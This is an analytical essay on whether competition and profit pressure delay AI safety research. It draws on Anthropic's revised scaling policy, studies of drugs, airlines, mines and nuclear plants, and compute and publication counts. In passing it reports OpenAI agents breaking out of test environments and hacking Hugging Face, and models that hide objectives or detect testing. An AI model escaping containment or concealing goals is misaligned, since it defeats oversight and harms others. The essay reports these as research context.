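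The assumption that competition delays safety work fits testing before release best, because a company has to wait for the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to less cautious competitors. Anthropic likewise tells investors in its prospectus that it needs a continuous run of new releases, which gives it a commercial reason not to wait.

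Frequent releases can also make slow research less useful, even without delaying it. Anthropic (2026) describes supporting an extensive laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was. The results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Executives describe much the same problem as the one in the formal models. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was open to a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

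The next month, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, to stop training a model that reached a dangerous level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Pausing now depends on Anthropic's lead over its rivals.

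Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter measures only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

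GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for the change. The company argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research. This argument closely resembles the race model, in which a company with a larger lead can put more effort into safety. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen, so the change is much stronger evidence of the effects the company expected from competition than of any effects competition had already had.

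In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers debated whether commitments like Anthropic's had ever meant pausing while rivals carried on. Anthropic describes its old policy fairly clearly as a commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not other frontier developers did the same.

Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition for the change. It found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it complained that government action on safety had been slow. Some of the security measures it might eventually need were impossible for a company to achieve alone. But it had been able to introduce an earlier set of safeguards by itself at a reasonable cost. This suggests the conflict between safety and competitiveness was fairly mild at first and that Anthropic expected it to get worse.

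In Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's model, one company's restraint can also influence its rivals. If the company convinces them that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down too, according to UChicago News. But such a promise is hard to make convincing, because rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a voluntary policy that the company can rewrite when competition intensifies.

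In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh describe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed for such a slowdown.

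Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Those companies can indeed benefit from rules that keep competitors from catching up. But a company that benefits may still be sincere in asking for common rules, since they would also let it slow down without falling behind. Its willingness to accept inspections and limits that cost it money would be better evidence of sincerity than its support for an essay calling for such rules. Companies paused some work in 2026 without an industry-wide agreement, and antitrust law may complicate any attempt to make one.

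### A race to the top

Competition could also reward companies for being safer. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and hoped that its 2023 policy would start one. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built filters much like Anthropic's to block requests for help with biological weapons.

The filters are better evidence than the frameworks because a filter uses compute and may block legitimate customers, while publishing a framework takes little effort. Even so, the order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the change. Its rivals faced the same dangers and may have wanted to act before regulators did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

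Suppose independent testers found that one company's models were much safer, and business customers moved to that company as a result. If its rivals then copied the expensive measures behind its success and kept them when money was tight, competition would clearly be improving safety. To show that competition was also bringing safety research forward, we'd need to see rivals start projects earlier or hire more researchers in response. Similarities between companies' policy documents can't show this. Discouragingly, Anthropic weakened its pause pledge when it expected the pledge to become costly.

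*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that companies may have a profit motive to develop safe AI but argues that fierce competition can distort their calculations. Competition could therefore push companies to fix visible faults while cutting back on work to prevent dangers that customers can't see.

### Profit, states and prestige

Removing the profit motive wouldn't necessarily end the race between AI developers. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2018, when it published a Charter expressing its concern about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A nonprofit that considers its rivals reckless has a reason to build advanced AI before they do, and its researchers may want the credit for being first.

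Governments can have even stronger reasons to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the view that a state, usually the United States, should try to reach AGI first out of national self-interest. A government that followed this view would avoid rules that slowed its own developers and would try to slow foreign developers. Fudenberg and Koh think their models may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

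Profit adds its own pressure to release early. Choi and colleagues note that early users supply data that improves a model, and that customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits. An early release can therefore bring years of revenue. Quartz reports that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay. A nonprofit that paid for its compute by selling access to its models would face nearly all of this pressure, while a developer with guaranteed funding and no customers would face much less.

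A desire for profit can also restrain a company in ways that national rivalry may not. A company that could earn good money in second place has relatively low enmity and can accept a rival's win. A government that considers an enemy's victory as bad as a disaster has an enmity of 1, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues implies that it would accept far more danger to stay ahead.

Nobody has measured how much of the competitive pressure on AI companies comes from profit, prestige or national interest, and the mix probably differs between rivalries. Money and prestige probably explain most of the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, because the two compete for the same customers, investors and staff, and the United States gains little if one beats the other. The race between American and Chinese developers would probably continue even if none of the companies sought a profit.

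## What has profit pressure done to safety and long-term research in other industries?

Economists have studied profit pressure in industries much older than AI, where they can count accidents, injuries and research projects over decades. The results are mixed. Drug companies neglect research that takes many years to pay off, and airlines and factories that are short of money tend to have more accidents. But American nuclear plants seem to have become safer after new owners took over who had more to gain from running them well. Apart from the drug studies, this evidence is about safety practices such as maintenance, training and supervision, rather than research.

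### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. Showing this takes longer if most patients would otherwise survive for a decade than if most would die within a year. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that hadn't spread.

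Patents make long trials especially unattractive to drug companies. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin because a rival might otherwise file first. If trials take three years, the company has 17 years in which nobody may copy the drug, but if they take 18 years, it has only two. Patients keep benefiting after the patent ends, but the company loses most of its profit to cheap copies.

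Budish and colleagues calculate how much of a drug's useful life the company can sell it under patent, counting later years for less. In simplified notation, the share is

(1 − d) / (1 − hd) × (h^T − h^20 × d^(20 − T))

Here T is the length of the trials in years. d is the value to society of a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now, allowing for the chance that a better drug replaces this one. h measures the company's extra impatience, and is 1 if the company is as patient as society. If d is 0.95, the formula gives these shares:

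| Length of trials | Years left on the patent | Share if h is 1 | Share if h is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 17 | 58% | 36% |
| 10 years | 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 18 years | 2 | 10% | 4% |

Even a perfectly patient company would therefore prefer drugs with short trials more strongly than society does, and impatience makes this worse.

To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, sorted by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with nearly 12,000 for cancers that had spread.

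This pattern alone doesn't show that profit is to blame, because early cancers might be harder to treat, or patients might want the drugs less. Blood cancers provide a useful check, because doctors can count blood cells to see whether a leukaemia drug is working, and regulators accept this early sign (a surrogate endpoint) in place of longer survival. Among blood cancers, higher survival rates didn't go with fewer trials. If blood cancers were simply easier to research, they should also have had more trials for patients with very poor survival, whose trials are short anyway, but they didn't.

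Governments also prefer quick results, so Budish and colleagues compared public and private trials. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate, the number of public trials fell by 8.6% and private trials by about 13%. Public agencies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

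This is unusually direct evidence because it compares profit-seeking funders with other funders in the same field. However, the registry didn't name the funder of about half the trials, and public agencies may deliberately pick up projects that companies leave alone. That would still be a sign of neglect by companies, but it would make the size of the difference harder to interpret. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of patents from that of impatience. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face.

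*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes the pattern, but its objection is weak. It finds that drug companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, three of which have high survival rates even when fairly advanced. But these cancers are also very common, so drugs for them have many potential customers. Budish and colleagues allowed for the number of patients, and found the same pattern when they compared early and late stages of a single type of cancer.

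### What an early sign of success is worth

Budish and colleagues also estimated the years of life lost because of long trials. Survival from blood cancers had improved more since 1973 than survival from other cancers, especially where trials would otherwise have been long. If survival from the other cancers had improved as much, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been about 13 percentage points higher on average, and patients would have lived roughly one year longer. Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life in total.

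This figure counts all the years of life lost because trials are long, including those that would be lost even if companies were as patient as governments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the profit motive. It is also very uncertain, with a statistical range of about 70,000 to 1.7 million years of life.

Surrogate endpoints can also mislead, since a drug may shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer. About two-thirds of the cancer drugs approved between 1992 and 2019 relied on surrogate endpoints, and only a third of those have since been shown to improve survival or quality of life, according to UCSF's *Study methods make the drug pipeline, and the methods are lacking*. US regulators require companies to run further trials after an accelerated approval, but patients can't be sure in the meantime that the drug will help them, as Forrest and colleagues (2024) note in *Preferences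 for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit*. Quick measures attract private investment, but some of it is wasted if the measure is poor.

### Airlines and factories that are short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year, since a crash can itself lower profits in the year it happens. Airlines had 7.4% fewer accidents when their margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. For an airline with an average accident record in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

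Differences between airlines' managers probably don't explain the link between profits and safety, even though good managers might produce both, because the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The main weakness is that accidents are rare. Her basic estimate falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance, and she found no clear link for the largest airlines. She suggests that regulators may watch those airlines more closely, or that those airlines may be able to raise money more easily.

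Later research complicates this. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. The most dangerous time may therefore be when a small saving could be enough for an airline to reach its target.

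Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, which makes them easier to study. Using US workplace injury records from 2002 to 2009, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt relative to its assets was followed by about 5.6% more injuries the next year. But debt might not be the cause. For example, companies with heavy machinery can borrow more easily, and heavy machinery is dangerous.

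To better isolate the effect of cash flow on injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw examined three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought back to the United States, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in oil prices. They compared the companies that each event affected with similar companies that it didn't. Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by about 8% to 12%. Another factor could in principle explain one of these results, but it is less likely to explain all three because the events were unrelated.

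Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Lenders can add to this pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans. Such a breach gives lenders more power over the company's spending.

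An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that a company can make its workplace more dangerous without breaking a rule.

This evidence is about a shortage of money, which isn't the same as the profit motive. Every airline in Rose's data wanted to make a profit, and the profitable ones were generally safer. A charity that ran short of cash might also put off repairs. Cohn and Wardlaw find that companies with more injuries are worth less to their shareholders, so cutting safety may hurt the owners too.

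### Mines in a boom

A boom can make a company less safe even as it brings in more cash, because it also makes each lost hour of production more expensive. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* examines US metal mines as world prices rose and fell. Injuries increased substantially and mines broke more safety rules when prices rose, but injuries fell when a mine's cash flow increased without any change in the value of producing more.

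Suppose a mine has to stop for a day to check its equipment, and a day's output sells for $100,000. The check costs $100,000 in lost sales. If the price of metal doubles, the same check costs $200,000 but protects the workers no better than before. The mine then has a stronger reason to skip the check, even though it can afford it more easily.

### Nuclear plants after a sale

From the late 1990s, US utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money quickly. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the others over the same period.

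| Measure of safety | Estimated change after the transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | 17% fewer |
| Fires | 46% fewer |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | 35% fewer |
| Workers' total exposure to radiation | 25% less |

These estimates are imprecise, but they rule out even a moderate increase in shutdowns, fires or enforcement actions. The reactors also produced more electricity after the transfers, so the improvement per unit of electricity was larger. The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), also concludes that safety improved.

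The explanation is that the new owners lost money whenever a plant shut down. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so it earns a large profit on almost every hour of operation. A price-regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power when a reactor stopped, but the new owners had to bear the loss themselves. Much of the work that prevents shutdowns also prevents accidents, so they had a strong reason to do it. They also couldn't easily hide problems, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at the plants and can close an unsafe one.

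The utilities had mostly belonged to investors too, so this compares weaker and stronger profit incentives rather than profit and no profit. The sales made profits depend more closely on how well the plant ran. Some utilities may also have repaired their reactors to attract buyers. Most importantly, Hausman couldn't measure the risk of a meltdown, which is the main reason people worry about nuclear plants. An owner that prevents many small faults might still neglect the risk of a rare disaster, especially as US law limits how much it would have to pay. Hausman (2014) also warns that some ageing plants may struggle to stay profitable, which could weaken the incentive that made them safer.

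### Would AI companies behave the same way?

In these industries, profit pressure did the most harm when money was short, when the benefits of safety were far off, and when outsiders couldn't easily see that a company had cut corners. Profit pressure helped when failures quickly cost the owner money and inspectors could shut down the plant. Frontier AI companies face some of the harmful conditions and some of the helpful ones.

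A shortage of money is probably not the main problem at present, at least for a company with as much cash as Anthropic, so the mines are a closer parallel than the airlines and factories. When demand for AI is booming, an engineer or a chip assigned to safety research could be earning a lot of money elsewhere in the company, which could put pressure on safety budgets. Those budgets could also come under pressure if demand fell, because Anthropic's commitments to its compute suppliers could leave it short of money. The evidence from airlines and factories would then become more relevant.

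The nuclear result applies best to failures that customers notice. If a chatbot stops working or deletes a customer's files, the company may lose sales that week, so it has much the same reason to prevent these failures as a plant owner has to prevent a shutdown. Hidden dangers, such as a model that conceals its objectives, don't create the same pressure, so we could infer little about them from a good record on everyday faults.

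Regulation differs even more. A US drug company that avoids a long trial usually can't sell the drug. No US agency has to approve a frontier model before it goes on sale, so an AI company can skip a long safety study and sell the model anyway. Neglecting long-term research in medicine leaves some drugs undeveloped, while in AI it would be more likely to result in companies selling products before anyone understands them well. Few AI companies face anything like the nuclear inspectors either, so it is risky to assume that profit would improve safety in AI as it seems to have done at the reactors.

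An AI company doesn't usually lose years of patent protection while its safety researchers work, so the cancer result applies much better to AI if impatience explains most of it than if patents do. Budish and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Their model also allows for spillover, where others benefit from research that a company pays for, and this affects AI companies too. In medicine, for example, no company would pay for an expensive trial of whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease, because anyone could use the result for free.

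The cancer study is also limited to trials, most of which test treatments that already exist. A successful trial leads to a product, whereas much safety research starts earlier, with no method to test, and may never produce anything a company can sell. Companies could therefore find it even less attractive than a long cancer trial, but nobody has measured that. The studies of airlines, factories and nuclear plants are a better guide to whether a company will monitor its models properly than to whether it will fund a new branch of interpretability.

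Impatience should be less of a problem in AI research than in cancer research, because AI research is much faster and few safety projects need 18 years. But how long a wait seems depends on the investor and the product. An investor who requires a return of 30% a year discounts a benefit two years away about as much as an investor who requires 5% discounts a benefit nearly 11 years away. Frequent releases also leave less time to benefit from a tool, unless it works on later models too.

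Quick tests could encourage companies to fund slow safety research, as blood counts did for leukaemia drugs. A company has more reason to pay for a new training method if it can see within weeks whether the method reduces deception than if it must wait for an accident that may never happen. However, the tests would have to predict how models behave in real use. Their predictive value is harder to establish than that of blood counts, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

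## How much safety research do AI companies do, and how much do they publish?

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work, according to a figure it released in September. Other estimates of companies' safety research are based on counts of papers and blog posts. These counts are easier to collect, but they depend on what a company chooses to publish.

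### Six per cent of research compute

According to Infobae, the figure covers 13 to 20 July and counts alignment, interpretability and evaluation as safety work. It is a share of the compute used for research and development, which excludes the compute used to answer customers' requests. If research and development used half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety work used about 3% of the total.

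Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, and journalists disagree about what it means. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), Business Today and Infobae all take it as the safety share of the research carried out by AI, which would be twice the share for Anthropic's research as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says instead that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports a range of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research, which fits the majority reading, but it describes the work as "safety monitoring", which is much narrower than safety research.

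The majority reading is probably right, but the overall share of research devoted to safety is 6% under either reading. If the majority is right, safety must have made up less than 6% of the research that AI didn't carry out. For example, if AI carried out a quarter of all research, measured by compute, safety made up only 4% of the rest. Large training runs directed by humans may explain much of the difference between AI-run research and the rest.

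Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Suppose 6% of a company's research compute goes to work that is mainly about safety, 84% to work that is mainly about capability, and 10% to work that serves both equally. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%. Splitting the mixed work evenly would give 11%, and counting all of it as safety would give 16%. We can't work out the amount of mixed work from the 6% alone, so the range of possible safety shares could be narrow or wide.

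Measuring research by compute also undercounts work that relies mostly on people, such as reading records of a model's behaviour. The 6% figure covers only one week, which is a bigger limitation for the question of delay. If profit pressure holds safety research back, the share should fall when the pressure rises, and a single week's figure can't show that. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them. A few years of figures could show, for instance, whether safety research gets a smaller share of compute in the weeks before a major release.

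Even a series of figures over time would need careful interpretation. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down together. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and then cuts its capability research from 94 units to 44. Safety's share rises from 6% to 12%, although safety researchers still have only 6 units. The slowdown would still give them more time before new models arrive, which matters if their tools have to be ready first.

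### What other measures of effort show

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training toward safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This figure is the size of the shift, not the total share of compute that OpenAI devotes to safety. Chen was responding to a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, including one where they hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

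The size of the shift is hard to judge without knowing how much of its compute OpenAI gave to safety before. If it had been giving 2%, it would now give between 7% and 12%, and if it had been giving 10%, it would now give between 15% and 20%. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its compute to safety, but that doesn't show how much it actually devoted. Some of the shifted compute may also go to protection rather than research. Chen said that OpenAI now monitors all its training runs, and the company puts the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring can stop an agent from doing harm, but it doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to build a better monitor.

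Staff numbers reflect some safety work that compute figures miss. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards teams, and that more than 100 others would follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are just under 2% of its staff.

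The transfers suggest that a worldwide shortage of experts wasn't the only limit on Anthropic's safety work, because the company already employed these people and had assigned them to other work. But an engineer who can build a good monitoring system can't necessarily invent a new interpretability method. Without a breakdown by team, we can't tell how much research the transfers added.

Companies can be compared properly only if they count in the same way. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing jobs, recording, for example, who ran each job, on which chips, with which model and for how many hours. The company would then adjust for differences in chip power, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. In their illustration, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute normally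 and 20% during a slowdown, when 51% goes to serving customers.

Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat a simple version of this system, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. That error would hardly hide a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%. But if it means six percentage points of a company's compute, it is as large as the safety share Anthropic reported. The system may therefore be too imprecise to track safety research, even if it can verify a slowdown.

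### A ceiling in dollars

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic gave no figure for spending on safety research. It called the returns on this research uncertain and said that the research competes with other work for compute, money and staff. This is an unusually direct acknowledgement that other work could crowd out safety research. But companies use prospectuses to warn investors about anything that might hurt the business, so the passage is weak evidence of how often safety research loses out on resources. thezvi reads the document as playing down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. If so, it may have given investors too pessimistic a picture of the company's safety budget.

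The compute share allows a rough upper limit on one part of that budget. Anthropic spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If its bill for compute and infrastructure was $8.95 billion, 6% of the bill comes to about $537 million. The true sum depends on how much of the bill paid for research:

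| Part of the $8.95 billion used for research and development | Safety research at 6% |
|---|---|
| All of it | $537 million |
| Half | $269 million |
| A quarter | $134 million |

The first row is an upper limit because Anthropic also uses compute to serve customers, and the 6% doesn't apply to that compute. It is only illustrative, since it applies the share from one week in July to the six months that had just ended. A large training run in the spring could have made the six-month share much lower, and a quiet month could have made it higher.

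The table also leaves out salaries, so total spending on safety research could exceed the ceiling for compute. For example, a hundred researchers at a hypothetical cost of $1 million each per year would add $50 million in half a year. Counting mixed work as safety research would also raise the total.

Even $134 million is about four times what the FTX Future Fund, a once prominent charitable funder, gave to AI safety in a similar length of time. On these assumptions, customers and investors pay for more safety research than the fund did, which counts against the idea that profit leaves no money for safety. The comparison doesn't show whether the same company would have spent twice as much under less pressure.

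### Counting papers

Data on published papers go back further than data on compute. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss and colleagues, examines papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. It compares five companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with six leading American universities.

The researchers searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a free database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used an AI model to help identify papers on safety or reliability, then sorted those papers into eight categories. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided credit in proportion to the number of authors at each. If two of a paper's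 four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

Strauss and colleagues report 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, among 9,439 papers in all. That total is puzzling because their figures for all generative AI papers, 2,157 from companies and 6,104 from universities, add up to 8,261. The sum reaches 9,439 only if the 1,178 safety papers are added to it.

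If the larger groups include the safety papers, safety makes up 18% of the companies' papers and 13% of the universities'. If they don't, the shares are 15% and 12%. After adjusting for authorship, Strauss and colleagues give 16% and 12%. By all three counts, safety makes up a larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities', which is the opposite of what we would expect if profit motives simply discouraged safety research.

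Part of the explanation may be that companies withhold more of their other research than of their safety research. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes every safety result but only a quarter of the capability results. Half of its 40 papers are then about safety, although safety was a fifth of its work. If it published just 10 capability papers, the safety share would rise to two-thirds with no additional safety research. A university that did the same mix of research but published nearly all of it would look less committed to safety than the company.

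### Which topics are thin?

The choice of topics may be more informative than the total. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with risks that appear when people use AI in ordinary life. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them. These are the authorship-adjusted counts for some of the subjects:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
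|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addictive features and related behaviour | 6 | 16 |

Universities wrote about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, but only 1.2 times as many on accuracy and more than six times as many on misinformation. Customers quickly notice when a chatbot invents facts, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who never bought anything from the company. The pattern therefore fits the economic prediction that profit changes the mix of safety research more than the amount.

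The numbers are small, though, and something other than profit could explain universities' lead in medicine, since those with medical schools have doctors and patients close by. A keyword search will also miss papers that describe the same problem in different words. A paper on accuracy may have been written to improve a product rather than to make it safer.

Most company research was about aligning the model itself and testing it before release. Only four papers in the database addressed moderation and filtering, the systems that block harmful requests or answers once a model is on sale. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

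Strauss and colleagues blame these gaps on both commercial incentives and a philosophy that focuses on unlikely disasters caused by very capable AI. Someone with that philosophy might study deception and neglect addictive chatbots even at a charity with no customers. The neglect of everyday harm is therefore poor evidence about research into catastrophic risks, which would also be scarce if profit alone set the agenda.

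Some company work is missing from the sample. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports companies publish alongside new models, which often contain extensive safety tests. They also didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and their data seem to omit one of OpenAI's most cited papers on training models to follow instructions.

### Has the share of safety research changed?

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tracked the share of research about safety at three companies over time. He collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. He used an AI model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety. He then classified each item as safety or not and fitted a curve for each company.

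Anthropic's share clearly fell over the period, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. If commercial pressure displaced safety research, we would expect the share to fall as a company's business grew, as it did at Anthropic. But OpenAI's share rose even though it was also becoming much more commercial.

The method provides only weak evidence in either case. As a reader pointed out in the comments on Finke's post, his program didn't read Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company posts a lot of its safety research. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there over the years, the measured share would fall even if the research grew. Finke suggests that Anthropic's product teams may just have started to write more. He also acknowledges that the statistical ranges for the companies overlap or nearly do.

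DeepMind's results have a different problem, because the company does a great deal of scientific research that is unrelated to its chatbots and can be published without helping its rivals. Another commenter argued that the important figure is the safety share of work on the most advanced language models, and that it can't be calculated from public sources because companies publish so little of their other work on those models. Counting titles also gives a short blog post the same weight as a two-year project.

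Neither count of publications covers xAI, and only the one by Strauss and colleagues includes Meta. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes very little is doing little safety research or keeping it secret.

### When results stay inside the company

When a company withholds a safety method, everyone else gets it later. Suppose a company finishes a test for hidden objectives in January and publishes it two years later. A rival that needs nine months to discover the same test gets it nine months late, and a university that can't run large models may have to wait the full two years.

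Critics call it "safety hoarding" when a company withholds safety methods to keep an advantage. Such withholding is most plausible when a method also improves the product. If a company finds a cheap way to stop its agents from deleting customers' files, they have less reason to choose that company once rivals copy the method.

Google DeepMind is the company most often suspected of publishing less for commercial reasons. Strauss and colleagues find signs of a general decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at DeepMind. They cite the journalists Heikkilä and Morris, who discussed in 2025 whether DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons. But DeepMind had also changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models, so some of its staff may have been building products instead of writing papers.

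This evidence covers AI research in general, and a company could restrict its capability papers while still releasing its safety papers. Finke gives more direct evidence, though from an unknown number of acquaintances. He says that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind report more difficulty than others in getting resources or permission to publish. One of his commenters thought that many companies were still good about publishing commercially useful safety work, which is the work they should have the most reason to withhold.

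Publishing safety research also has commercial benefits. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies can adopt safety methods once they are public, and that responsible practices attract good staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He clearly benefits if people believe this account, and his examples are about hiring rather than publishing. Still, a company that wants a reputation for safety has to publish work that other researchers respect.

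AI companies may leave safety research unpublished for many reasons unrelated to profit. Describing how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Records of real conversations may contain private information. Researchers in every field also tend to leave failed projects unpublished, partly because writing them up takes time and brings little credit, although reading about a failure could save another team a year of work.

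A company can withhold information for both commercial and safety reasons. In 2026 Anthropic gave Model Evaluation and Threat Research access to internal data to study how fast the company was developing AI, then removed a lot from the published report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and might also help others develop AI faster. He acknowledged that the removals made the findings harder to check.

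Both of his reasons are credible, and either could explain the same redactions, so we can't tell from this case whether the motive was profit or caution. A better test would be whether companies release commercially valuable results that are harmless to publish as quickly as other results. If they do, hoarding is probably rare.

OpenAI, by contrast, published how the perplexity of its models had changed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower value means better predictions. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. The disclosure covers only the early stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, but it shows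 that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes publish information that helps its rivals. Companies could also publish safety methods if their executives see enough benefit in a common standard.

### When AI does the safety research

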